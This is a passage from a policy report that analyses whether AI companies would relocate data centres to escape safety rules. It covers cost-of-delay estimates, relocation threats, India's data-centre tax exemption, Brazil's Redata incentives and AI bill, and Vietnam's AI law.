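Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and that OpenAI uses them. Reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle, or the two together can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. OpenAI would then be running its model weights on another company's machines. India's new tax holiday leads to a similar split. Foreign cloud companies qualify only if they buy data-centre services from an Indian company, so an Indian firm operates the building while the cloud service, and often the AI model, is foreign. National totals such as Malaysia's do not show these arrangements, which determine who can physically reach the weights.

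The hosting that has already begun in India and the UAE, described earlier, is inference. The size of the sites also suggests inference for now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call a 100-megawatt site large but no longer big enough for frontier training, and OpenAI first took 100 megawatts from Tata. Stargate UAE could plausibly train a frontier model if it reaches 1,000 megawatts. Operators can change a site's purpose, though, so the stated one is a weak guide to how the site will be used. The same paper assumes that a data centre trains models while its chips are new and moves to inference as they age.

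### What decides where a data centre goes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, including India and the UAE but not Malaysia, Brazil or Vietnam. For each country they estimated the cost of chips, construction, power, staff and tax, and the time from project approval to the first running chips. They then calculated a "life-cycle value" from twelve years of costs and revenues and the value of the business at the end, discounting future amounts at about 6% a year. Their headline results average a case where the operator waits for a grid connection and one where it burns gas on site until the connection arrives.

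The UAE came first, 3.5% ahead of the United States. Finland and Canada followed, India was fifth and Germany last. Countries with shorter waits generally ranked higher. The estimated typical wait is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI sites first, while an American developer has to deal with several utilities, grid operators, regulators and landowners.

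They also changed one factor at a time for an American site worth roughly $10 billion over its life.

| Change to a 100-megawatt American site | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550m |
| Electricity price doubles | $441m |
| State tax incentives end | $338m |
| Three-month delay | $178m |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172m |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60m |

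Labour and construction are much cheaper in India, but building there takes longer. The authors estimate 39 months for an Indian site that waits for the grid, against 30 for an American one. If India could build as fast as the UAE, it would overtake Finland, Canada and the United States. Its tax holiday could be worth more than half a billion dollars to an eligible 100-megawatt site, about as much as a year's delay costs. The authors think fast approvals would be a cheaper way to attract the same companies.

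These estimates are rough. The authors have moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States, and the Indian grid estimate relies on two projects by one company, Colt. The authors also assume equal revenue in every country, which leaves out India's customers, one of its main attractions. This omission is large because a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to life-cycle value, more than the UAE's whole advantage over the United States.

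The ranking also omits AI safety rules, so it can't show that they are unimportant, only how much they would have to cost to outweigh a few months' delay. Developers' choices when the grid is full are more direct evidence. Some have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because of the German grid backlog, and the EU AI Act applies equally in both countries.

Some rules attract data centres. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) uses data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024 to examine what happened after countries restricted transfers of personal data abroad. A language model graded each country's privacy law on a seven-level scale, and a human reviewer who graded a random sample of 20 laws agreed with it every time. During the period, 71 countries had a law at least as strict as the GDPR, the EU's data-protection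 law. The study compares openings before and after each country's change with openings in countries that made the change later or not at all.

Across all countries, a stricter law was followed by 0.68 more data centre openings a year, a rise of 21%, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect was clearer in countries whose industries sell mostly to consumers and so handle more personal data. They gained about 1.3 openings a year, or 33%, which is statistically significant at the 5% level. Larger economies gained about one a year, on weaker evidence, and smaller economies gained none. Neighbouring countries did not lose data centres. Stricter laws also did not affect cryptocurrency mines, which process no personal data. This makes it less likely that government subsidies introduced at the same time explain the increase.

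The companies in this study seem to have built locally to comply with local rules. OpenAI's Indian service, set up partly for financial firms, fits that pattern, but the study does not cover it directly. Kässi and Lehdonvirta grade India's general privacy law as one of the more permissive, and they leave out rules for single industries such as finance. They also count buildings, so a small server hall counts as much as a gigawatt campus. The result probably applies to inference, which often handles customers' data and benefits from being near them. Training does not need customers' data or need to be near them, so it could happen almost anywhere with enough power.

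### When would escaping a rule pay?

A developer gains by moving its computing to escape a safety rule only if

p × S > C + D + R

A developer gains by moving abroad if pS > C + D + R. S is what it would save by no longer complying with a safety rule, and p is the probability that the rule really stops applying after the move. C is the extra cost of building and running the site abroad, D is the cost of starting later, and R is the cost of added risks such as war, seizure or the theft of model weights. If p is zero, no saving is big enough to motivate the move. If C + D + R is negative, because the hub can supply electricity sooner, the company would move anyway, so the rule doesn't explain the move.

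The cost of delay is the easiest to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE cost $7.6 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, leaving it idle for one year wastes about $1.5 billion. That is probably a little high, because chips usually arrive at the end of construction and a late project may not have paid for them yet. Doubling the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for a 100-megawatt site gives $1.1 billion for a one-year delay. For a three-month delay, the two methods give similar figures of $380 million and $356 million.

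Complying with safety rules appears to cost far less than a delay. If a lab employed 200 people full-time on frontier safety rules at $500,000 each, a deliberately high estimate, it would spend $100 million a year. A one-year delay at one 200-megawatt site would cost as much as 11 to 15 years of that spending. A lab that cared only about money would do better to break California's law, which has a maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

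The UAE needs a fuller calculation because building there is normally faster than in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues left the war with Iran out of their main ranking, but they also modelled two war scenarios that combine delay with higher construction and insurance costs. Applying their percentages to a 200-megawatt site worth about $20 billion gives a rough estimate of the saving a lab would need.

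| Scenario for 200 MW in the UAE | Compared with the United States | Saving needed to justify the move |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from the war | About $700m better | None |
| Six-month delay, other construction costs up 10%, insurance at 0.5% of capital cost a year | About $340m worse | $340m |
| One-year delay, other construction costs up 20%, insurance at 1% a year | About $1.6bn worse | $1.6bn |

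In the first scenario, a lab would go to Abu Dhabi even if there were no safety rules. The middle scenario is a closer call than advocates of either view might expect. The $340 million cost of moving, spread evenly over twelve years, is about $28 million a year, and a demanding safety law could easily cost a large lab that much. So the cost of moving alone doesn't rule out regulatory arbitrage.

The scale of the move matters more. A lab's compliance costs hardly depend on how many data centres it uses, because it writes one safety framework and tests each model once. The cost of moving, however, grows with every megawatt. To escape a rule that depends on location, the lab would have to move all the computing that the rule covers, which would cost $1.7 billion at 1,000 megawatts in the middle scenario.

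Hosting AI abroad is very unlikely to exempt a company from the safety rules now in force, because they apply based on who develops a model or where it is offered. New York's scope clause is the exception, but a Californian lab would gain very little by avoiding New York's rules, because it would still owe almost the same duties to California.

Labs would have a stronger financial reason to move abroad if a rule delayed their work instead of adding paperwork. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while they completed a security assessment. If a law kept a lab from using its newest chips for that long, the lab would lose hundreds of millions of dollars for every 200 megawatts of computing capacity. If a limit on training covered only computers inside the United States, a lab would have good reason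 to train its models abroad, and nothing would stop it. None of the three state laws requires official approval before a lab trains or releases a model.

### Threats to leave

A threat to leave can work even when the move would lose money. OpenAI gave Britain such a warning in February 2025, when the government was consulting on whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work. The government preferred to allow it unless the rights holder opted out, while OpenAI wanted a broad exception with no opt-out. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI warned that "complex, expensive compliance requirements will give AI developers incentives to train models elsewhere". It added that developers would be likely to "deprioritize the market" if Britain demanded more sensitive disclosures than other countries. Tech Monitor reported that Google argued excessive transparency requirements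 could hurt British competitiveness. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, suggested that compulsory licensing might drive companies to develop their models in more lenient places.

A company's threat to train its models abroad is more believable when the issue is copyright than when it is safety rules. OpenAI described copyright as "inherently territorial" and objected to any attempt to apply British law to models trained abroad. If that is right, a company that trains in Japan would almost certainly avoid British copyright law. It could also save a lot of money, since it might otherwise have to license enormous amounts of text. Legislators who hear the same warning about a frontier safety law should ask whether moving would let a company avoid that law, and whether it would save the company much money.

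In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) argued that China could profit from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states", because state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It asked for relief from state laws for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. This warning about losing to a rival does not depend on any American lab moving. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, reads it as a prediction that AI development will move to places with minimal oversight, which goes further than OpenAI did. Anthropic did warn about relocation, in a statement Abiri also quotes, but gave a shortage of energy as the cause.

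Abiri replies that such warnings overstate how much regulation slows companies down. The evidence comes mostly from other industries. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, while approvals rose. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised 15% more funding. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration and inflexible labour law.

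These cases are a good answer to the claim that any rule must slow a company down, but they are less useful against a particular company's threat to leave, because none of them measures what a frontier safety law costs an AI developer. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. The Chinese evidence is also mixed. ERNIE Bot took six months to clear the process, but most leading Chinese models later did so within weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork. The burden of a rule seems to depend heavily on how predictable it is.

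Abiri also mentions Britain, where the government put off a comprehensive AI bill partly because policymakers worried that overly prescriptive rules might scare off investment. This looks more like a case of companies successfully threatening to leave, but policymakers could have had that worry without any such threat.

### Companies that moved, withheld or waited

The clearest example of a developer training abroad for legal reasons again involves copyright. Stability AI, a London company known for its image generators, has said that all its training takes place outside the United Kingdom, according to *Permission to Learn*, a report by the British think tank Onward. Onward says legal uncertainty over copyright leads developers to train in places such as the United States, Japan and Singapore. Britain is also slow to connect data centres to the grid, which may be part of the reason. The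 destinations Onward lists are all rich countries with computing industries of their own, and none is among the five hubs.

The closest thing to a threat over a safety law came in May 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not operate under the planned AI Act. OpenAI was considering giving up a market, not relocating servers. Abiri cites the report as an example of companies' resistance to regulation. The EU passed the Act the following year, and in 2025 OpenAI said it was actively working with the EU's AI Office on the details of its transparency duties.

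Meta withheld a product when it excluded EU users from its Llama 4 licence, but the licence terms do not specify which European law was the problem, and the decision had nothing to do with where Meta trained the model. Baidu, by contrast, waited for its regulator and then released ERNIE Bot in the same country.

As long as Abu Dhabi can offer power as quickly as Texas, it is hard to tell whether looser safety rules draw AI companies there. Mumbai would be a better test, because the wait for a grid connection there is 39 months. If an American lab began training frontier models in Mumbai despite that wait, the tax holiday and Indian customers would explain part of the choice, but it would be reasonable to ask whether looser safety rules also played a part.

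## What does India offer AI companies, and what does it ask of them?

India's main offer to foreign AI and cloud companies is a tax exemption that runs until March 2047. To get it, a company must rent its computing capacity from an Indian operator, sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller and file information with the tax authorities. None of these conditions concerns the safety of AI models. India's AI safety policy consists of voluntary guidelines and an institute with no legal powers, although an older cybersecurity rule is stricter about stolen model weights than California's law is.

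### Why foreign companies wanted an exemption

Foreign companies with servers in India used to risk paying Indian tax on business with customers elsewhere. A country can tax part of a foreign company's profit if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, which usually means an office or a factory, but Indian authorities have sometimes counted equipment too. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) describes a 2018 ruling about processing devices at the premises of MasterCard's Indian customers. An Indian subsidiary owned and maintained the devices, but the ruling still treated them as the foreign company's place of business because that company controlled them and used them for its core work.

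By that reasoning, an American lab that rented machines in Mumbai to serve customers in Brazil might owe Indian tax on its Brazilian income. The lab could avoid this risk by renting machines elsewhere.

Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman proposed the exemption on 1 February 2026, and the Finance Act containing it became law on 30 March, according to RegFollower. It covers 21 tax years, from 2026–27 to 2046–47.

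### Who qualifies

A foreign company now qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- It buys data-centre services from a site in India that an Indian company operates, as owner or tenant.
- It does not itself own or operate any of the site's physical infrastructure or resources.
- It makes all its sales to users in India through a reseller that is an Indian company.
- It files whatever information the tax authorities prescribe.

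Under the original terms, the government had to approve each foreign company and each data centre by name, and the Indian operator had to own the site. An amending act removed both approvals and let the operator lease the site, as PRS Legislative Research's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* explains. The act received the president's assent on 17 August 2026, and its data-centre changes apply retroactively from 1 April, according to Rao in *India's Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026*. The government can still add conditions for data centres by rule, but it does not appear to have done so yet.

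The reseller condition keeps some of the income from Indian customers taxable in India, because the reseller pays ordinary Indian tax on its profit. Lawyers disagree about whether the foreign company's profit on those sales is also taxable. Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* (2026) treats services to Indian customers as outside the exemption. Vasudevan and colleagues think a company that resells computing or storage can argue that all its service income is exempt, including what Indian resellers pay it. They find the argument weaker for a streaming service, which uses the data centre only as an input to something else. A chatbot subscription seems to fall between the two.

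The 15% safe-harbour margin matters when the Indian operator belongs to the same group as the foreign company. Such a group could leave almost no profit in India by having the operator charge very little, so tax law requires the price that unrelated companies would have agreed. Companies and officials can argue about that price for years. Under the safe harbour, the tax authorities accept the price without detailed checking if the operator earns 15% on its costs. An independent operator such as Tata negotiates its price. The draft rules fixed the terms for three-year blocks, according to Mondaq, and KPMG's *India* (2026) reports that the final rules broadly follow the draft.

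### A worked example

Suppose an American company's Indian subsidiary spends $100 million a year running a data centre. With the 15% margin, it charges its parent $115 million and makes a $15 million profit. India taxes that profit at about 25%, the usual rate for Indian companies that choose the simpler of the country's two tax regimes.

The parent uses the site to sell AI services worth $200 million to customers outside India. After paying the subsidiary $115 million and spending $45 million on other costs, it makes a profit of $40 million. Without the exemption, Indian officials might have attributed half of this profit to the servers in India. Rao's *Budget 2026 Explainer* gives the tax rate for foreign companies as about 35% before surcharges.

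| Profit | Indian tax without the exemption | Indian tax with it |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary's $15m | $3.8m | $3.8m |
| Parent's $40m from customers abroad | $7.0m, if India claims half the profit | None |
| Total | $10.8m | $3.8m |

The one-half share is only an assumption. The real share would have been decided in a tax dispute, and one benefit of the exemption is avoiding that dispute. The parent may still owe tax on the $40 million in its home country.

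If the parent also sold to Indian customers, it would need a reseller. A reseller that bought $50 million of services, sold them for $55 million and spent $1 million on its own costs would make a $4 million profit and pay about $1 million in tax.

Indian data-centre companies, including Yotta and ESDS, objected that the exemption favoured foreigners. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw replied that domestic operators would be treated on a par with foreign firms, according to Outlook Business' *Domestic Data Centres to Get Same Tax Benefits as Foreign Firms*. Opposition members also criticised the exemption in Parliament, and Sitharaman answered that it came with "structural conditionalities", as MyInd's *$70 billion data centre push takes centre stage* (2026) reports. The August changes kept the reseller requirement and the ban on foreign ownership but removed the approvals.

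### What is running and what is planned

OpenAI already serves Indian customers from machines in India, but the capacity in its agreement with Tata, 100 megawatts at first and possibly 1 gigawatt later, is still only planned. The February 2026 agreement makes OpenAI the first customer of HyperVault, the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services. OpenAI said the purposes were keeping data in India, security and "long-term domestic capability", and that the site would meet the requirements of government workloads. This suggests the capacity is meant for inference for Indian users, more than 100 million of whom used ChatGPT each week at the time.

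HyperVault's next project is for customers worldwide. In September it announced that it had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 gigawatt, which it will build in phases as customers sign up. The Pioneer's *TCS's HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026) names no customers but says the campus is intended for frontier AI companies and large cloud providers. The Express Tribune's *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion* (2026) says it is meant to support AI training. If an American lab trained frontier models there, that would be the kind of test described earlier for Mumbai. The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026) reports that five other Indian states also competed for the project.

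Tata's $7.4 billion budget is about a fifth of Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE, a project of the same size, so it probably leaves out the chips.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committed a combined $80.5 billion to AI and data centres in India, according to *India Rises as Global Data Centre Hub Amid US, Europe Capacity Crunch* (2026), which summarises a report by ICICI Securities. The same report lists more than 10.5 gigawatts of capacity for which developers have so far acquired only land. That is about eight times India's operating cloud capacity.

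### Do the tax conditions affect safety?

Lok Sabha's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) sets out the tax law's old and new conditions side by side, and they deal only with ownership, resale, information and dates. None of them covers how a company tests its models, whether it has a safety framework or how it protects its weights.

India could have used the data centre approvals it dropped in August to promote safety. The IT ministry had to approve each data centre, so it could have asked about security before granting a tax benefit worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In February, the Press Information Bureau had presented the approvals as regulatory oversight. By August, the tax department considered the required information filings sufficient and dropped the approvals to make business easier, according to its answers in TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other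 Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*. Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026) reports that Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had lobbied against an "approval heavy scheme" and against unrelated conditions on investment, capacity or sourcing.

India loosened a tax procedure to attract business, but this is weak evidence of a race to the bottom because there is no sign that the ministry had planned to use the procedure for AI safety.

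The ownership condition could make weights harder to protect. A developer worried about theft may want to own the machines that hold its weights and control who has access to them. But Vasudevan and colleagues warn that a foreign company may still face tax claims if it controls the infrastructure by contract or owns some of the equipment. The law does not define what it means to "own" or "operate" a data centre when a customer has dedicated racks. A developer can probably solve this by having an Indian subsidiary own the equipment. A developer that has no such subsidiary and rents from an independent operator has a tax reason to leave more of the security to that operator.

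### India's rules on AI safety

India has no AI-specific law. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025, are voluntary and advise against a separate AI law for now. One of their seven principles puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. The guidelines recognise severe risks, including loss of control over AI systems and threats to national security. They recommend a risk assessment framework suited to India, a national database of AI incidents and voluntary commitments by companies. They set no capability thresholds and do not require developers to test models before release.

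For anything binding, the government relies on existing laws.

| Existing law | What it requires | Does it address severe AI risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency (2022) | Companies and data centres must report cyber incidents within six hours, including attacks on AI systems | Yes, for theft of weights |
| Information Technology Act (2000) and its rules for online platforms | Platforms must label AI-generated media and quickly remove unlawful content when ordered to | No |
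| Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) | Companies must protect personal data and respect people's rights over it | Only through its security duty |
| Criminal and consumer law | Fraud, impersonation and unfair trade practices are punishable | Only after harm has happened |

The CERT-In rule covers thefts of model weights that the American state laws leave out. If intruders copied a lab's newest weights from a site in Hyderabad, the data centre would have to tell CERT-In within six hours of noticing, even if nobody had been hurt. In this respect, weights moved to India come under a stricter rule. However, CERT-In has no duty to pass the report on to American regulators.

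India's data-protection act exempts Indian companies from most of its duties when they process foreigners' personal data under a contract with a foreign client. This exemption suits a hosting hub, though the companies must still take reasonable security measures.

Section 69 of the Information Technology Act also lets Indian officials order whoever runs a computer to hand over or decrypt information stored on it, on grounds that include national security and investigating crimes. Parliament wrote the section with communications in mind, but its wording appears to cover model weights, since they are also stored information, which may worry developers.

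The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which Vaishnaw announced in January 2025, is a network of universities and research organisations that work on testing methods, standards and risk research. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, which Rao reports has a total budget of about $109 million for 2026–27. No statute gives the institute powers, so a developer that runs its models in Hyderabad can decline to deal with it, and the institute cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

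### The argument over a light approach

The government argues that existing laws already cover many of the harms that AI causes. Using a deepfake to defraud a pensioner, for example, is fraud with or without an AI law. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's most senior official, said at the launch of the guidelines that the government would use existing legislation wherever possible. The guidelines also favour leaving room to adapt as the technology changes. India also wants Indian companies to build and adopt AI quickly, and the government fears that early rules would slow them down.

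India took a stricter approach in March 2024, when the IT ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-up founders protested, and about two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with one that had no permission requirement.

Critics of the light approach object that existing laws mostly punish harm after it happens, while the worst risks from frontier models call for testing beforehand. Fraud law, for example, doesn't help determine whether a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Some members of the governing party also want binding rules. In December 2025 Bharti Pardhi, one of its members of Parliament, introduced a bill to create an AI ethics committee and fine companies that break its rules. The bill is unlikely to pass, because Parliament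 last passed a bill from a member who wasn't a minister in 1970.

The critics' case is weakest for American labs, which California's law covers wherever their computers are. It is stronger for the data centers themselves, which neither California nor India's safety institute has the power to inspect. It is strongest for a future Indian developer that trains a frontier model and sells it only in India, because in practice only Indian law would apply, and it would not require the developer to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

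## What do Brazil and Vietnam offer AI companies, and what do they ask of them?

Brazil and Vietnam are trying to attract data centres while writing AI laws much broader than India's voluntary guidelines. Brazil offers tax relief on servers and in return asks for low-emission power, low water use, research spending and a share of computing capacity for Brazilian customers. Its general AI bill is still stalled in Congress. Vietnam's general AI law, partly modelled on the EU's, has been in force since 1 March 2026. Neither country currently requires companies to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities solely because they were trained there.

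### Brazil's tax relief for data centres

Brazil's exemption covers a company's equipment, while India's covers a foreign company's profits. Brazil's regime, Redata, suspends import duty, the IPI tax on manufactured goods, and the federal PIS/Pasep and Cofins levies on sales when a data centre buys servers, network gear or components. *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*, from the news agency of the Câmara dos Deputados, Brazil's lower house, lists AI training and inference among the services covered. If the company meets its obligations, the suspension can become a zero rate.

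President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva created Redata in September 2025 by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect as law immediately but lapses unless Congress passes it within 120 days, not counting recess. In a technical note on data centres' environmental impact, law professors Torres and Piscitelli (2025) list competitiveness, technological leadership and "digital sovereignty" among the government's stated aims.

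Congress never voted on the measure, which lapsed on 25 February 2026. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had passed a replacement bill early that day, according to Particle.news' *Senate Pressed to Pass Redata Tax Breaks for Data Centers*. The bill was then pending in the Senate for six months. Ten parliamentary groups and 26 industry associations published a manifesto calling for a vote, and supporters warned that investment would otherwise go to rival countries. This is the relocation threat described earlier, applied to a tax bill with no safety rule at stake.

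The Senate approved the Redata bill on 1 September, according to MLex's *Brazil approves data center bill with tax incentives for foreign firms* (2026), and Lula signed it on 15 September as Law 15.504. Ten weeks later, no data centre could use it, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data center tax break is stuck in Brasília* (2026). Companies could not apply until the government issued a decree with the detailed rules, and Lula had not decided whether power from natural gas would qualify.

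The delay matters because most of the tax relief is about to expire. The suspension of the IPI, PIS/Pasep and Cofins taxes ends on 31 December 2026, when a wider tax reform takes over, and only the import-duty relief continues for the full five years, according to the law firm Machado Meyer. The government originally estimated that it would lose R$7.3–7.5 billion in revenue over three years, including R$5.2 billion in 2026, according to Particle.news' *Lula Signs Redata, a Tax-Incentive Regime to Attract Data Centers to Brazil*. About 70% of the expected benefit therefore fell in a year that is nearly over. Unless Congress extends the relief, both the cost to the treasury and the benefit to companies will probably be far below R$7 billion.

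According to *Carta Aberta ReData* (2026), an open letter from the technology industry association Brasscom, Brazil's states are also discussing a cut of up to 90% in ICMS, the state sales tax, on data-centre equipment.

### What Redata asks in return

The conditions below come from the final text of the bill, as set out in the law firm BMA's *Redata* (2026), and from the Chamber's summary of the law.

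| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Home market | Offer at least 10% of the computing installed with the tax relief to customers in Brazil, or to public bodies or research institutions |
| Research | Invest 2% of the value of the tax-favoured equipment in Brazilian research and development, at least 40% of it in the North, Northeast and Centre-West |
| Power | Meet all electricity demand from renewable or low-emission sources |
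| Water | Use no more than 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour, measured every year |
| Sustainability | Meet further criteria that the government will set by regulation |

A company that buys $1 billion of servers under Redata must spend $20 million on research in Brazil, including at least $8 million in the three poorer regions. It must also offer 10% of the computing capacity to Brazilians, and it may not export that share or keep it for itself even if there is no local demand. If it would rather sell everything abroad, it can instead invest another $100 million, or 10% of the equipment's value, in research. For a site in the Northeast, the requirements fall to 8% of capacity for the home market and 1.6% of the equipment's value for research.

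The water limit is strict. A data centre whose computers draw 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so it could consume at most about 44 million litres of water, or 120,000 litres a day. Evaporative cooling, which saves electricity by using up water, normally needs far more.

Redata suits a hosting hub because 90% of the capacity can serve customers abroad. Its conditions are meant to give Brazil some of the computing and research money and to limit the strain on water and the climate. None of them covers the models that run on the machines, the security of their weights or the developer's safety framework.

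### The argument over gas and the people living nearby

The bill that the Chamber passed required "clean or renewable" power, which excluded fossil fuels. In the Senate, Laércio Oliveira, who represents the gas-producing state of Sergipe, proposed an amendment to also allow low-emission sources, defined as those with little environmental impact and low greenhouse-gas emissions. Senators adopted the broader wording but cut the definition, so the government has to decide what "low-emission" means. BMA reports that the Senate treated this as a change of wording, not substance, so the bill did not need another vote in the Chamber.

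The day after the Senate vote, the energy minister, Alexandre Silveira, called for gas to qualify. Jornal de Brasília's *Redata aguarda regras sobre energia e importação após sanção de Lula* (2026) reported in late September that governments and companies were pressing for their preferred energy sources. Its *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers* (2026) reported that by 24 November a disagreement between ministries was holding up the rules, and the industry feared the regime would lose much of its substance.

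Brazil weakened a condition here, but the pressure seems to have come mainly from its own gas industry. BMA cites the association of gas distributors, which attributed the Senate's decision to lobbying by parliamentary groups and industry bodies in several states. The change is therefore weak evidence of a race to the bottom.

Critics of the law object that its environmental safeguards are vague. MLex describes their concern for land where Indigenous peoples, riverside communities and Quilombolas (descendants of people who escaped slavery) live. The Senate's cuts strengthen this objection. According to Senator Eduardo Braga, removing the reference to low environmental impact particularly helped hydroelectric power. Dams can flood riverside communities' land. Brazilian planners expect data centres to need 5.6 gigawatts by 2030 and 20 gigawatts within ten years, and they expect Redata to bring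 that demand forward.

A separate bill, PL 3018/2024, would regulate AI data centres directly. A Senate committee held a public hearing on it in August, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *26ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática* (2026).

### Brazil's AI bill

On 10 December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed PL 2338/2023, the bill that could put safety duties on developers. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the bill sorts AI systems into risk levels by their effect on human life and fundamental rights, and sets rules for each level. The bill would give the national data-protection authority a central role and give people affected by automated decisions rights to transparency and human review.

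The Senate's version also sets duties for developers of general-purpose and generative systems. They would have to assess likely risks, including systemic risk, which the bill defines by effects on fundamental rights instead of by training compute. Before releasing a system with systemic risk, a developer would have to document its tests and the risks it could not remove, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties resemble the EU's. But the bill's definition fits discrimination or mass disinformation better than a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, although such a weapon would violate the right to life. Regulators would have to decide how much testing for dangerous capabilities the bill requires.

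Under the bill, these duties apply when a system is put on the market. A lab that trained a model in Brazil and sold it only abroad would therefore have a good argument that the duties did not apply to it.

The Chamber has moved slowly on the AI bill. Its special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to a summary by the digital-rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the two houses could agree on a text (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July Congress postponed it again until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de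 EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

The national industry confederation, Google and Meta resisted the bill in the Senate in late 2024, Brasil de Fato reported. An opinion article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) argued that the law could create uncertainty instead of the predictability it promises if the Chamber left the text unchanged. Copyright is also in dispute. Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026), a law firm's alert, lists the open questions as how much detail developers must disclose about training data, whether people can opt out, and whether developers must pay.

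Copyright rules may matter more than safety duties for a country that wants to host training. A developer could avoid expensive copyright payments in Brazil by training elsewhere, but the safety duties would still apply if it sold the model in Brazil.

Other members of Congress want stricter rules. Two AI bills reached the Chamber on 24 and 25 February, as it was voting on the Redata replacement. One of them, PL 762/2026, would require certification before a high-impact AI system could operate in Brazil, and would make providers liable to consumers for damage from system failures, even when the provider was not at fault. Certification could delay a release, which would cost a lab far more than the paperwork. If "operating" included running a model on Brazilian servers for foreign customers, the bill could also discourage hosting.

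Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a member of the Chamber, was responsible for drafting both the Redata text and the Chamber's version of PL 2338. In June he asked for priority for the data-centre incentives but ruled out adding them to the AI bill (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). Three months later the tax relief had become law, while the AI bill was still pending. This shows that Congress found the incentives more urgent, but it is weak evidence that Brazil is holding back AI rules to attract data centres, because the disputes with the Senate, the elections and copyright are enough to explain the delay.

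### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025. The English text in LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025) divides AI systems into three tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Those that could do significant damage to life, health, rights, national interests or security | Conformity assessment before use, risk management, logs, human oversight and periodic inspection |
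| Medium risk | Those that could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI | Notify the science ministry, disclose that AI is involved, explain the system on request |
| Low risk | Everything else | Answer officials' questions if there are signs of a violation |

The company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, called the provider, is responsible for classifying it. Providers of high-risk systems must notify the ministry of the classification. The provider usually also does the conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements, or hires a registered body to do it. Some high-risk systems need outside certification. Decree 142/2026 sets out the details, and the official list of high-risk systems has 46 entries.

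The definition of high risk is broad enough to include a chatbot that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. But the law classifies systems partly by sector of use and how many people they affect. That approach works well for medical or hiring software but badly for a general-purpose model, which has no fixed use. The law has no threshold for training compute, no duties specific to frontier models and no requirement to publish a safety framework.

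A foreign company that provides a high-risk system in Vietnam needs a legal contact point there. If the system requires outside certification, the company also needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative. Systems already running on 1 March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Officials can suspend a system before these deadlines if it could cause serious damage.

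The law excludes activities "exclusively for the purpose of national defense, security, and cipher", where cipher means cryptography for the state. A company's commercial model is not exempt just because the army also uses it. But a version that a ministry runs only for security work would fall outside the law, including its rules on incidents and human control. "Security" could cover a lot of police work if officials interpret it broadly.

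### Training in Vietnam for customers abroad

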